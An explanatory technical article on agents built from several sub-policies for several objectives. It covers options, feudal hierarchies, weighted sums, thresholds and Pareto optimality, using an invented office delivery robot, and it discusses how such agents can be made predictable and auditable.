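# Agents built from several policies for several objectives: how the parts are combined, checked and audited

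## Objectives, policies, options and controllers

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act so that it collects as much reward as possible. The reward is usually one number per step, but many tasks have several objectives. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the examples of vehicles that should save both travel time and fuel, and transport systems that should cut both commuting time and pollution.

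One way to build an agent for such a task is to train several sub-policies, each for one objective or skill, and add a controller that decides which of them acts or how their outputs combine. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) compares this at length to splitting a large program into modules, which people can update and debug locally without thinking about the whole. The comparison makes the agent seem somewhat more modular than it is, because a software library has a documented interface, while a learned policy has only the behaviour its training produced. Policies that behave well alone may also behave badly together.

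The running example is an invented delivery robot that carries parcels along the corridors of an office building and picks a speed and a heading ten times a second. It has three sub-policies. Deliver drives to the recipient's door, Keep-clear keeps the robot at a distance from people, and Save-charge limits energy use and returns to the dock when the battery runs low. In an empty corridor with a full battery, all three output nearly the same movement. But when the robot has a parcel aboard, a tenth of its charge left and a group of people between it and the lift, they output three different movements, and the robot can make only one of them.

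### The decision problem

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts, ⟨S, A, p, r, γ⟩: the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the reward function and a discount factor. A state of the robot holds its position, the positions of people nearby, the parcel's destination and the battery level. The transition probabilities are

p(s′ | s, a) = the probability that the next state is s′, given state s and action a.

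"Markov" refers to the assumption in that formula that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the designer leaves the battery level out of the state, two situations that look identical to the robot have different futures, and the assumption fails.

An objective is one thing the agent is meant to achieve or respect, measured by its own reward or cost signal. With three objectives, the reward at each step is a vector with three entries:

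r = (r₁, r₂, r₃) = (delivery, clearance, charge).

Suppose the delivery entry is 10 at a hand-over and 0 otherwise, the clearance entry is −1 for every step within a metre of a person, and the charge entry is minus the energy used in that step.

The return from time t onwards is the total of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The choice of γ can decide a trade-off before anyone has discussed it. At γ = 0.99, a delay of 100 steps, which is ten seconds for this robot, shrinks a reward to about 37% of its size. At γ = 0.9, the same delay shrinks it to less than a hundredth of a percent. An agent with γ = 0.9 therefore has practically no reason to keep its battery from going flat in an hour.

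A policy π gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation:

π(a | s) = the probability of taking action a in state s.

The Q-value is the return that the agent can expect after taking a given action in a given state and then following a given policy:

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | state s, action a, then policy π].

The words "then policy π" especially matter when there are several policies. Deliver's Q-values are calculated as if Deliver will keep control of the robot, so they don't account for the controller switching to Save-charge a second later.

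### Comparing policies on several objectives

With a single reward, any two policies can be compared from a given starting state because either one has a higher expected return or they tie. With a vector of rewards, each policy has a vector of expected returns. As Roijers and colleagues explain, vectors are only partially ordered, so two policies may not be comparable.

Suppose that three policies for the whole robot have these values, again invented, where higher is better on every objective:

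| Policy | Delivery | Clearance | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −4 | −6 |
| B | 7 | −1 | −5 |
| C | 6 | −2 | −5 |

B does at least as well as C on every objective and better on two, so B dominates C. In general, a policy with values Vᵢ dominates one with values V′ᵢ when Vᵢ ≥ V′ᵢ for every objective i and Vᵢ > V′ᵢ for at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other policy dominates it. If these three were the only candidates, A and B would both be Pareto-optimal, since A delivers more and B disturbs people less.

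To choose between A and B, someone has to decide how much clearance a delivery is worth, which more computation cannot settle. They can do this through a scalarisation, a rule that turns the returns into one number to be maximised, or by inspecting the candidates and picking one. A designer may also put a hard limit on an objective. Roijers and colleagues distinguish such constraints from ordinary objectives because any policy that breaks one ranks below every policy that meets them all, however well it does on the other objectives.

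An agent built from optimal sub-policies is not necessarily Pareto optimal. Each of the robot's three sub-policies may be the best available for its own objective, yet the robot can still keep turning back and forth between a recipient's door and the dock. This uses charge and delivers nothing, so almost any steadier policy would dominate it.

### Options and irregular decisions

An option combines a sub-policy with conditions for starting and stopping it, which the sub-policy alone does not determine. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states in which the option may start. The policy π picks the actions while the option runs. The termination condition β gives the probability that the option stops in each state.

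One of their examples, docking with a battery charger, suits the delivery robot well. The option may start only where the charger is in sight. Its policy steers the robot to the contacts. The option stops with probability 1 when the robot has docked or the charger drops out of view. The docking policy only has to be defined where the charger is in sight, because the option never runs elsewhere. An ordinary action also counts as an option that always lasts exactly one step, so a controller can choose from a set that includes both ordinary actions and longer options.

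The controller in this scheme is a policy over options. It picks an option that can start in the current state, and that option's policy selects every action until β ends the option. The controller picks again only after that, so its decisions come at irregular intervals. Deliver might take forty seconds to reach a door along an empty corridor and three minutes along a busy one, and docking might take eight seconds. These durations depend on the option's policy, its stopping condition and what happens in the corridor, so neither the designer nor the controller fixes them in advance.

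Sutton and colleagues proved that this irregularity is manageable. Take any MDP and a fixed set of options on it, and let the agent choose only among those options and run each one to its end. The resulting process is a semi-Markov decision process, a well-studied kind of model in which actions take varying amounts of time. The proof is short. Where an option ends, how much reward it collects and how long it takes all depend, statistically, only on the option and the state in which it started. The controller can thus attach a Q-value to each option o:

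Q(s, o) = E[rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ)],

where k is the random number of steps that the option lasts and V is the value of carrying on from the state in which it stops. The factor γᵏ is where duration enters. At γ = 0.9, whatever follows a five-step option keeps 59% of its value, and whatever follows a twenty-step option keeps 12%.

Their illustration is a grid of four rooms, with two options in each room that lead to its two doorways. When the goal was in a doorway, planning with the eight doorway options found an optimal policy for the entire grid in two rounds of calculation. After the same two rounds, planning with single moves had assigned correct values only to cells within two steps of the goal. The set of options also limits what the controller can achieve. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could never finish the task, because they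 all end in doorways.

If the models of the options are correct, a plan that the controller makes from them is guaranteed to achieve its planned value. Sutton and colleagues contrast this with planning methods that simplify the states instead, which generally have no such guarantee. The guarantee applies only to the average, so a robot can still do very badly on a particular run.

Even if every option uses only the present state to choose an action, the combined agent's action also depends on which option is active. For example, a robot arm can pass through the same position when picking an object up and when putting it down, but need to move in opposite directions. A log of states and actions is then not enough to explain the movement, so the designer has to log the active option too.

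### Controllers that set subgoals

In other hierarchies, the controller sets a target and leaves the level below to reach it. Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* describes an early version for a maze. "Managers" of large regions issued commands such as "south" or "search here" to managers of smaller regions, down to the level that moved. Under a rule called reward hiding, a lower level earns its reward for carrying out its command, whether or not the command was sensible. A delivery robot built this way would reward its lower level for reaching the lift even if the parcel belonged on the same floor. This makes each level easy to check against its commands. But the design also hid information between levels, so a sub-manager had no access to the task its manager was pursuing, and explaining a movement requires the commands from every level.

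The manager's commands to the worker also need to mean something. *FeUdal Networks*, a later neural version of the idea, could have been trained as a single network, with gradients passing from the worker's actions back into the manager. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) rejects this approach because the manager's goals would then become internal variables with no meaning of their own. It instead trains the manager so that each goal stands for a useful direction of change over a set number of steps. This matters to an auditor, who can make little use of a recorded goal without knowing what would count as reaching it.

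In a goal-conditioned hierarchy, one low-level policy takes the goal as an extra input and learns to reach many goals. Klissarov and colleagues regard the goal as a label that identifies an option, so this scheme is closely related to the options scheme but offers many more options. The timing often differs. In *S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026), the manager issues a new subgoal every c steps, with c fixed. *S3* adds a reward that steers the manager towards subgoals that the worker reaches reliably. For example, a nearby hallway junction may be preferable to a narrow doorway that the worker only sometimes gets through. Srivastava and Jerath report better results than two earlier methods in three simulated tasks, with five training runs each. The reward encourages predictable behaviour during training, but this is weaker than a limit that someone can derive.

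*Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) lists three main families: options, feudal hierarchies, and planners that find intermediate goals by searching a graph of states already visited. It also describes methods that use the high level only during learning and then let the low-level policy run alone. Such an agent acts without a controller, so there are no controller decisions to record.

### Combining the parts

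A controller can combine sub-policies in four basic ways, and a design may mix them:

- It runs one sub-policy at a time and switches between them.
- It adds up the sub-policies' Q-values for each possible action and takes the action with the highest total.
- It blends the actions, for example by averaging the three speeds and headings under weights from a gate, which is a controller that outputs a weight for each sub-policy.
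- It lets one sub-policy overrule the others, so that Keep-clear can halt the robot whatever Deliver outputs.

The theorem about options covers only a small part of this list. Klissarov and colleagues point out that it assumes the agent runs each option to its end, and that it doesn't apply when a controller interrupts options or combines several of them to select an action. A designer who adds values or blends actions needs another argument for how the combined agent will behave.

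Such an argument should show that the system is predictable and auditable. A system is predictable when someone can derive limits on its behaviour beforehand from its parts and the rule that combines them. This doesn't require forecasting every movement. For example, it would be enough to show that the robot never exceeds half a metre per second within two metres of a person its sensors have detected. A system is auditable when its records show which part and which objective led to an action, and when someone can test those records against its behaviour, for instance by running the named sub-policy again on the recorded state and comparing the result.

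A robot can have either property without the other. A speed governor on the motors sets a firm limit even if the robot keeps no records. A learned controller may log the active sub-policy at every step even though nobody can predict which one it will pick in a crowd. A system called "hierarchical" also doesn't necessarily have separate parts. Klissarov and colleagues use the term even for a single neural network whose options exist only implicitly in its parameters, and such a network has no separate part that a record could identify.

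The designer first defines the trade-off by deciding what each objective measures and at what point the objectives are combined. The designer then trains the sub-policies, sets when each may start and must stop, chooses the rule that combines them, and decides whether any objective has priority or a veto. Verification follows, before the robot operates around people. Recording and auditing come last, but the combining rule largely determines what a record can show. If the controller runs one sub-policy at a time, the record can identify which one was running, whereas a controller that blends sub-policies may produce a movement that none of them output.

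## Stating the trade-off and choosing where the objectives are combined

Before training, the designer has to write down what counts as a good outcome when the objectives conflict. This is usually a weighted sum, a set of thresholds or a strict order of priority.

### Weights, thresholds and priorities

A weighted sum multiplies the return on each objective by a weight and adds up the results:

f(V) = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + w₃V₃.

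The weights are exchange rates that the designer has to supply, though sometimes a market sets them. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine whose policies yield different amounts of several minerals, where the weights are the prices per kilo. Once someone has fixed the weights, the task turns into an ordinary one with a single reward, because weighting the rewards at every step gives the same total as weighting the returns at the end:

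w · E[Σ γᵗrₜ] = E[Σ γᵗ(w · rₜ)].

But the effect of a weight depends on the units of its objective. Take policies A and B from the earlier table, with returns of (10, −4, −6) and (7, −1, −5) for delivery, clearance and charge. Under weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, A scores 4 and B scores 3. If energy is recorded in units a tenth of the size, the charge returns become −60 and −50. A then scores −6.8 and B scores −6, so B ranks higher even though the weights and the robot's behaviour are the same. The length of a step matters too. The robot loses one point of clearance for every step it spends near a person, so if it made twenty decisions a second instead of ten, the clearance penalty would double. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) warn in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that an objective on a much larger scale can dominate the sum even when its weight is small.

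Choosing weights also means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which Roijers and colleagues consider much harder than picking from a set of actual candidates. They therefore suggest computing the candidates first when nobody can state the weights.

With thresholds, the designer sets the lowest acceptable return on some objectives and maximises the rest, for example "at most two seconds per trip within a metre of a person, then as many deliveries as possible". Each threshold is a number in natural units, which is probably easier to justify to others than an exchange rate between objectives. The designer must also decide what the robot should do if no policy meets every threshold. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) gives one such rule as a step function, with a fixed utility at or above the threshold and zero below it. Under that rule, a policy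 that just misses the threshold scores the same as one that misses it by a wide margin, so a learner gets little guidance on how to improve.

A strict order of priority ranks policies by the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. Designers have to rank the objectives but don't have to give them numerical weights, and changing the units doesn't affect the result. However, no gain on a lower objective can make up for a loss on a higher one. With clearance first, B beats A, and would still beat A if A made a thousand deliveries. Exact ties are also rare among measured returns, so the lower objectives hardly ever count. Designers can make them count more often by setting a threshold and treating all policies with enough clearance as tied. Training a policy to follow such an order requires special algorithms.

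### A policy that no weighted sum selects

Suppose the robot serves two wings of the building, and the deliveries to each wing are a separate objective. Three policies are available:

| Policy | North wing | South wing |
|---|---|---|
| North-only | 10 | 0 |
| South-only | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

The policy Both loses some deliveries because the robot spends time crossing the building. It is still Pareto-optimal, since every other policy does worse in one wing, and it is the only policy that gives each wing at least 4 deliveries.

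Let w be the weight on the north wing and 1 − w the weight on the south. North-only scores 10w, South-only scores 10(1 − w), and Both scores 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least a half, so one of the single-wing policies always scores 5 or more. The Both policy therefore never wins, whatever the weights. If it earned 6 on each wing, it would win for every w between 0.4 and 0.6.

A threshold of 4 on each wing picks Both, while a strict order picks one of the others. Other rules keep the weights but don't simply add the weighted returns. Tchebycheff scalarisation picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, here (10, 10), is smallest. With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 5 for each single-wing policy and 3 for Both. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that varying the weights in this rule can reach every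 Pareto-optimal policy, including deterministic ones that weighted sums miss. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) uses another rule for fairness, which sorts the returns and gives the largest weight to the worst one. With 0.7 on the worse-served wing and 0.3 on the other, Both scores 4 and the single-wing policies score 3. These rules still need comparable units, and they make training harder. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanazawa and Gupta, 2023) notes that the Bellman optimality equation can't be used with the Tchebycheff rule. Standard methods use that equation to calculate the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it.

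If the robot tosses a coin each morning to choose between North-only and South-only, it averages (5, 5), which dominates (4, 4). Li and colleagues prove more generally that, in finite problems where any state can be the starting state, the average returns achievable by policies that may act at random form a convex solid with flat faces, with the deterministic policies at its corners. Weighted sums can then reach every Pareto-optimal policy, but Qiu and colleagues point out that the weights give less control over the result. In the robot's case, North-only, South-only and every lottery between them tie at 5 when w = 0.5, and North-only alone scores highest when w = 0.51, so no weight singles out the even split.

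### Acceptable on average or in every episode

The coin toss gives the south wing ten deliveries on one day and none on another. A manager who looks at monthly totals may not mind, but someone in the south wing waiting for medicine will. So the designer has to say whether the average over many episodes must be acceptable or each episode must be. Rădulescu and colleagues give a formula for each, where u is the function that turns a vector of returns into a utility:

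- Utility of the expected return: u(E[Σ γᵗrₜ])
- Expected utility of the return: E[u(Σ γᵗrₜ)]

Let u be 1 if both wings get at least 4 deliveries and 0 otherwise, and let each episode be one day. The coin toss has an expected return of (5, 5), so the utility of its expected return is 1. But every day is either (10, 0) or (0, 10), so its expected utility is 0. The policy Both scores 1 on each measure if it makes four deliveries to each wing every day. But its expected return of (4, 4) is also an average, and could come from days of (8, 0) alternating with days of (0, 8). A designer who cares about each episode needs to see the spread of outcomes, which the mean doesn't show.

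With a weighted sum, the two formulas always give the same answer, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. So no choice of weights on these deliveries can penalise the coin toss for its bad days. Rădulescu and colleagues also say that most of the literature on planning and learning with several objectives uses the utility of the expected return. A result about the expected return is weak support for a rule that applies to every trip, such as "never within a metre of a person". Kanazawa and Gupta add that people often prefer deterministic policies in deployment because random ones are hard to predict and to quality-check.

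A per-episode demand can also make the right action depend on what the agent has already collected. Roijers and colleagues give an example in which only the smaller of two totals counts. In one state, the agent can add (4, 4) or (0, 5) to its totals. If it arrives with (3, 3), it should take (4, 4) and finish with a smaller total of 7. If it arrives with (5, 0), it should take (0, 5) and finish with a smaller total of 5, because taking (4, 4) would leave it with 4. An auditor who sees only the state would find these choices inconsistent, so the log has to include the running totals. In one of their methods, Siddique and colleagues add the rewards collected so far to the state for much the same reason.

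### Four places to combine the objectives

The designer can combine the objectives in the training data, the reward, the value estimates, or the choice of policy or action.

Combining the objectives in the data means choosing which experience a policy learns from. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (Zhang, Xiong and Zhang, 2026) estimates how much each trajectory, a recorded run of states, actions and rewards, helps or harms learning. It fits a statistical model that predicts a policy's performance from the set of trajectories in its training data, so it can detect trajectories that help only in combination. Policies trained on data selected this way earned 27% more reward than those trained on data selected with earlier attribution methods. Such estimates can connect a behaviour to the data behind it, but no part of the resulting policy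 belongs to a particular objective.

Combining the objectives in the reward is the simplest choice, and it loses the most information. The designer can still log delivery, clearance and charge separately while the robot runs, but that log records the rewards the robot received, not which objective led to an action. *ORPG* (2026), a method for language models trained on several rewards, combines the objectives slightly later. It computes a separate training objective for each reward, and from that a gradient, the direction in which the reward would change the model's parameters. It then reconciles the gradients. Someone watching the training could see the direction for each reward, although training produces a single policy.

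An agent that combines value estimates keeps a separate Q-value for each objective and applies the weights only when it picks an action. Its log can then show, for example, that entering the lift scored 6 for delivery and −2 for clearance. Those numbers are forecasts, so an auditor also has to check how accurate they were.

The last option keeps each sub-policy intact and uses a controller to choose among them or combine their actions. The designer can then remove an objective without retraining a network trained on several objectives together. Running one sub-policy at a time also produces clearer records.

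Combining the objectives later generally gives an auditor more to examine. But each part may then learn with less knowledge of the others, which is the main argument for training one policy on all the objectives.

### One policy or several

That argument is strong when the weights are known and fixed. Any combination of sub-policies is itself a way of acting in the same environment, so it cannot score higher on the weighted sum than the best single policy. Roijers and colleagues show that an ordinary deterministic policy attains that best score. A single policy can also learn how the objectives interact, for example that the robot can recharge at a dock on the way to its next delivery. If separate sub-policies outscore a single policy on a fixed sum in an experiment, the single policy must have fallen short of the optimum because of its training or the form of its network.

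If the weights may change, the designer can train one network that takes them as an extra input. Siddique and colleagues describe a method called Envelope that samples many weightings during training and appends the weights to the state. An operator can then shift the robot towards saving charge without retraining it. Kanazawa and Gupta regard this as much more efficient than training an ensemble, but because the network optimises weighted sums, it will not find a policy like Both. Their own network instead takes a random number drawn at the start of each episode and learns to map different numbers to different compromises, which can in principle include Both. An auditor can see from the weights what the operator asked for, but must run the policy and measure the result to learn which compromise a random number produces.

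*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025) compares a weight-conditioned policy with one trained on a fixed, equally weighted sum. Both control a walking humanoid robot that should follow commands and yield to pushes. The conditioned policy trained stably across a range of weightings, and the fixed-sum policy was less robust. However, the paper notes that the sizes of the two reward curves aren't directly comparable, because the weightings differ. The comparison is decent evidence that conditioning doesn't prevent learning, but weaker evidence that it improves the result.

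Zhang and colleagues take a middle course and use a small set of policies, each covering part of the range of weightings. The literature calls this "multi-policy" learning, which *TREX* (2026) defines as learning a set of policies for different trade-offs. Unlike Deliver or Keep-clear, each policy is a complete agent. For each run, the router picks the policy with the highest weighted return. If the objectives are aligned, one policy is enough. If two objectives conflict, two policies are enough as long as no compromise beats a random choice between the extremes. A compromise that does, such as (6, 6), requires a further policy.

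They measure conflict by comparing how often each policy visits each state and action with the average over the whole set. The measure is 0 when the policies behave identically and at most K − 1 for K policies. Their bound on the reward lost during learning grows with the square root of one plus this number, so other things being equal, it is twice as large for four policies with nothing in common as for four identical ones. In experiments, the routed set beat the strongest baseline by 4.3% on the simulated robot tasks in Meta-World. On the multi-objective tasks in MO-Gymnasium, it improved hypervolume, the volume of possible returns that a set of policies dominates, by 8% on average. These gains are modest. A router that maximises a weighted sum would still never choose Both.

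A more direct test of separate sub-policies comes from Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*. In their main task, a robot on a 30 × 30 grid feeds up to eight wandering cats, each of which disappears after a fixed time. Each cat has its own policy, which outputs a move and a bid, and the highest bidder controls the robot for a set number of steps. Bidding costs reward, which discourages a policy from always bidding high. The single policy trained on the summed reward, with the same number of environment samples. The researchers ran ten random seeds and also tested two Atari games, Assault and Air-raid, treating each enemy ship as an objective:

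| Method | Cat feeder | Assault | Air-raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidding, every bidder pays | 72.5 | 576.6 | 3,870 |
| Bidding, only the winner pays | 49.4 | 556.1 | 3,903 |
| Separate policies, learned urgency scores | −10.3 | 310.8 | 2,438 |
| Single policy | −14.2 | 358.6 | 3,549 |

The cat-feeder score is the number of cats fed minus the number that disappeared, and the single policy's score is the best from three versions with different reward designs. The gap is very large, and Shabadi and Mallik suspect that the single policy couldn't learn which action had earned which reward. The Air-raid results give this some support. Agents in that game saw four frames at once instead of one, and the single policy came close, with a remaining gap much smaller than the spread across seeds.

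Two details limit what a designer can conclude from this result. First, the objectives were all of one kind, so the bidding policies shared a network that learned from every objective on each sample. Deliver and Save-charge could not share as much. Second, splitting the agent helped only when the rule for choosing among the parts was good. The method in the table's third row also trains separate policies, but it selects among them by learned urgency scores, and it did worse than the single policy in both Atari games.

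*Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (Maus, Atamna and Glasmachers, 2025) reports a much smaller difference in a simulated recycling plant. In the specialised pair, one agent chose between 2 sorting modes and the other chose among 11 pressing actions. The single agent chose among all 22 combinations and received the unweighted sum of the two rewards. When the agents could attempt invalid actions, such as using a busy press, all scored below zero and the specialised pair did best. When the software removed invalid actions, all improved greatly and the single agent finished slightly ahead. A simple hand-written rule beat every learned agent in both conditions.

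The comparison between one agent and two is weak evidence. Maus and colleagues trained each agent from one random seed, so testing with ten seeds doesn't show how much the results depended on luck in training. Each agent trained for 100,000 steps, so the pair had twice as much training in total as the single agent. The two specialists also controlled different machines, so their choices never conflicted over a single movement, as those of Deliver and Keep-clear do. The more useful finding for the delivery robot is probably that removing impossible actions from the menu helped more than the choice between one agent and two, and a designer can do this with either.

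## Training the sub-policies and fixing when each starts and stops

The designer must choose the reward that each sub-policy learns from. One option is to give each sub-policy its own reward. Save-charge, for example, would learn from energy use alone, and the designer could then run it by itself and measure whether it saves energy. The other option is to train all the sub-policies on the overall task reward and let a division of labour emerge. This requires less knowledge of the task, but leaves the designer no standard to test each sub-policy against.

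### Training each sub-policy on its own reward

Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, train a controller and its options at the same time but reward them separately. Their method, SOL, repeats four steps:

1. The controller picks an option and the number of steps it will run, which can be 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128.
2. The option acts for that many steps and earns its own reward at each one, for example the change in the agent's health.
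3. The controller earns the total task reward from those steps and picks again.
4. After a batch of such runs, the learning algorithm updates each policy from that policy's own reward.

A recorded run of an option ends when the controller switches, so it doesn't show what the option would have earned by carrying on. SOL fills the gap with the option's own value estimate, V̂, for the state where it stopped. With n steps left before the switch,

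V(sₜ) ≈ rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV̂(sₜ₊ₙ),

where all the rewards are the option's own. The formula leaves out whatever the other options do after the switch. They influence an option's training only through the states in which it starts.

Henaff and colleagues built two small tasks in which an agent has to switch between behaviours at the right time. In the first, it fights a room full of zombies and must sometimes retreat to heal, which takes dozens of steps and earns no points, much as the delivery robot must sometimes charge while parcels are waiting. One option was rewarded for the change in score and the other for the change in health. All the comparison agents levelled off at about five kills, including a "flat" agent (one without a hierarchy) that learned from a tuned mix of both rewards. SOL kept improving well beyond that. In the second task, the agent has 40 steps to collect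 gold and leave by a staircase. The best plan earns 28 points. SOL came close, and the other methods earned between 20 and 23.

The largest test used NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. After 30 billion steps, about two weeks of computing, SOL scored higher than the flat agents. Adding the health reward to a flat agent's reward didn't help, probably because it discouraged fighting. A hierarchical agent that learned from the task reward alone did no better than the flat agents. On these tasks, the agent needed both the hierarchy and the separate rewards. The comparison leaves out older hierarchical methods, which are too slow to train at this scale. A delivery robot would need a good simulator, since 30 billion steps at ten a second would take 95 years on the real robot.

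Separate rewards also let the researchers check what each option had learned. They measured how much of each reward every option collected, and found that the score option gained points and lost health while the health option recovered health. But the health option also fought any monster that attacked it, so its name described its reward but not its full role. At the lowest experience level, the controller chose it 96% of the time, and the agent gained experience by waiting for weak monsters to come.

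SOL trains each option as if it will stay active for the rest of the episode, as *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) points out. This assumption causes the training's main drawback. For Keep-clear, the best way to spend a whole episode might be to drive into an empty storeroom and stay there. If the controller calls Keep-clear for two seconds to let someone pass, Keep-clear will start driving to the storeroom, when moving aside would have been enough. The designer could train Keep-clear for short turns instead, but its best behaviour would then depend on how the controller uses it, and a new controller might require a new Keep-clear.

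Another cost is that the controller can only use behaviours that some option provides. Matthews and colleagues cite a result that splits the agent's total loss over T steps into two terms:

total loss = loss while the controller learns + T × (best value with any policy − best value with these options).

The second term keeps growing no matter how well the controller learns. To shrink it, the paper's method, HBS, has the controller output a weight for each reward instead of picking one option. A single weight-conditioned policy, like those in the previous section, then maximises the weighted sum until the controller sends new weights.

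HBS was tested on NetHack for 40 billion steps with five rewards: revealing new parts of the map, going back up a level, finding better armour, eating and gaining experience. The controller could set each reward's weight to one of three values, which makes 243 combinations. HBS learned more slowly than the other methods at first, overtook them at about 5 billion steps and finished with a higher return. It found one side branch of the dungeon, which an agent can only enter by going back up, about twice as often as the next best method. Adding rewards generally improved HBS, whereas SOL got worse as its number of options grew.

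Matthews and colleagues conclude that the gains from hierarchy in this experiment probably come from better exploration. The experiment gave little support for the usual argument that hierarchy helps an agent plan far ahead. Changing the controller's discount factor made little difference, and HBS with a factor near 0.99, which gives little weight to anything more than a few hundred steps away, still beat a flat agent with 0.9995.

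The parts are harder to test in HBS than in SOL. A log of the weights shows which objectives the controller was prioritising, but Matthews and colleagues don't require any single reward to produce sensible behaviour by itself. There may therefore be no Save-charge sub-policy that a tester can run separately, so the tester has to run one policy under many weightings.

### Writing a reward for each level

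Both methods need someone to supply the rewards. Henaff and colleagues also tried generating them automatically, by rewarding each option for visiting states from which a classifier could tell it apart from the others. On the two small tasks, this variant learned more slowly than SOL but reached a similar final score. The designer has to find out after training what each option does.

Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, start from written instructions instead. Suppose the building manager tells the delivery robot, "Return to the dock after each delivery, and drive slowly while carrying a parcel to a door." The first half is about which sub-policy should follow which, and the second is about how one of them should move. Qian and colleagues give each kind of instruction its own reward:

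- r_H(o⁻, s, o) rewards the controller for starting option o in state s when the previous option was o⁻.
- r_L(s, o, a) rewards the low-level policy for taking action a in state s while option o is active.

An ordinary reward r(s, a) doesn't depend on the current or previous option, so it cannot be higher for docking after a delivery than for docking after anything else. Qian and colleagues prove that the pair of rewards can express strictly more than an ordinary reward. But if the designer added the current and previous options to the state, a single reward could express both rules too.

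In their system, L2HR, a language model turns the instructions into the two rewards. The system adds these to the existing rewards for the whole task and for completing each subtask. Qian and colleagues report that, in numerical experiments and studies with people, the resulting agents still completed their tasks and followed instructions better than agents with ordinary designed rewards. The split also helps with testing, because a tester can use the sequence of options to check whether the controller respected the order, and the recorded speeds to check whether Deliver drove slowly. But someone still has to check the generated rewards against the instructions, because the agent trains only on the rewards.

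### Training every part on the task reward

Option-critic, which Bacon, Harb and Precup introduced in *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016), needs no separate rewards. It learns the options' policies, their stopping rules and the controller together from the task reward. Two updates shape the options. The first makes an action more likely when it leads to a higher task return. The second changes β(s), the probability that option o stops in state s, in proportion to

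−(Q(s, o) − V(s)),

where V(s) is the value of letting the controller choose afresh. As *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) explains, an option that is worth more than a fresh choice becomes less likely to stop, and so runs for longer.

An option is rarely worth more than V(s) when the controller chooses well. If the controller always picks the best option, V(s) equals the highest Q(s, o), so no option can be worth more. Suppose Deliver is worth 5.0 in some state and Save-charge 4.9. While Save-charge is running, its difference is −0.1, so the update makes it more likely to stop. For Deliver the difference is 0, so the update doesn't make it any less likely to stop. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) gives a more general reason why options tend to disappear in the long run. Single actions are enough to solve any MDP optimally, so the task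 reward provides no lasting incentive to keep longer units.

A common remedy is a deliberation cost, η, which sets how much better another option must be before it replaces the current one. The update then uses Q(s, o) − V(s) + η. With η = 0.2, Save-charge's difference becomes +0.1, so the update makes that option run longer. The designer has to choose η, and if it is too high, one option can grow until it covers the whole task. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes both this failure and the opposite one, in which options shrink to a single action. In both cases, the agent is effectively doing ordinary reinforcement learning with extra components.

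These failures also make the options' names unreliable. Suppose a designer trains Deliver, Keep-clear and Save-charge separately, then improves all three together with option-critic. The updates no longer tie Save-charge to energy. If Deliver happens to be slightly better at reaching the dock, the controller uses Deliver for docking, Deliver gets more practice at it, and Save-charge drifts into another role or none. The old names would still appear in the log, so an auditor would need to test whether each option still does what its name suggests.

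Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, found that options may look useful without having distinct roles. Option-critic performs better as the designer adds options, and this improvement remained when they forced every option to stop after each step, so the learned stopping rule wasn't the cause. They traced the problem to too little exploration inside each option. In about three-fifths of the states in a typical option, the policy had settled on the first action that looked good and never changed, a failure they call "policy necrosis". Adding options didn't repair any individual option, but it reduced the chance that every option failed in the same state from 59% to 4%. When Liu and Jing restored exploration, one option was enough to solve the task.

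On this account, the third option is a spare copy that happens to work in some states where the first two are stuck, rather than a distinct skill such as docking or delivery. The account comes from one recent paper, but it is consistent with Henaff and colleagues' finding that their task-reward-only agent did not beat the flat ones. They also note that the original option-critic experiments mainly showed benefits on new tasks, without a clear improvement over a flat policy on the original task.

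*The Termination Critic* (2019) trains the stopping rule to make the state where an option ends predictable, rather than to maximise the task reward. This kept the options from collapsing into one policy, even though their policies were all maximising the same reward. An option that reliably ends near the lift is also easier to name and test than one that ends wherever stopping happened to earn more task reward.

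Separate rewards are the better starting point for a robot that someone must audit, because they give the tester something definite to measure. They don't guarantee that a part behaves as intended.

### When an option stops

There are four common stopping rules. The table shows how long each can leave the delivery robot's controller waiting, with steps of 0.1 seconds:

| Rule | What ends the option | Longest wait |
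|---|---|---|
| Fixed length of 16 steps | A step count | 1.6 s |
| Length chosen by the controller, up to 128 steps | A step count set at the start | 12.8 s |
| Learned termination | A probability computed at each step | No fixed limit |
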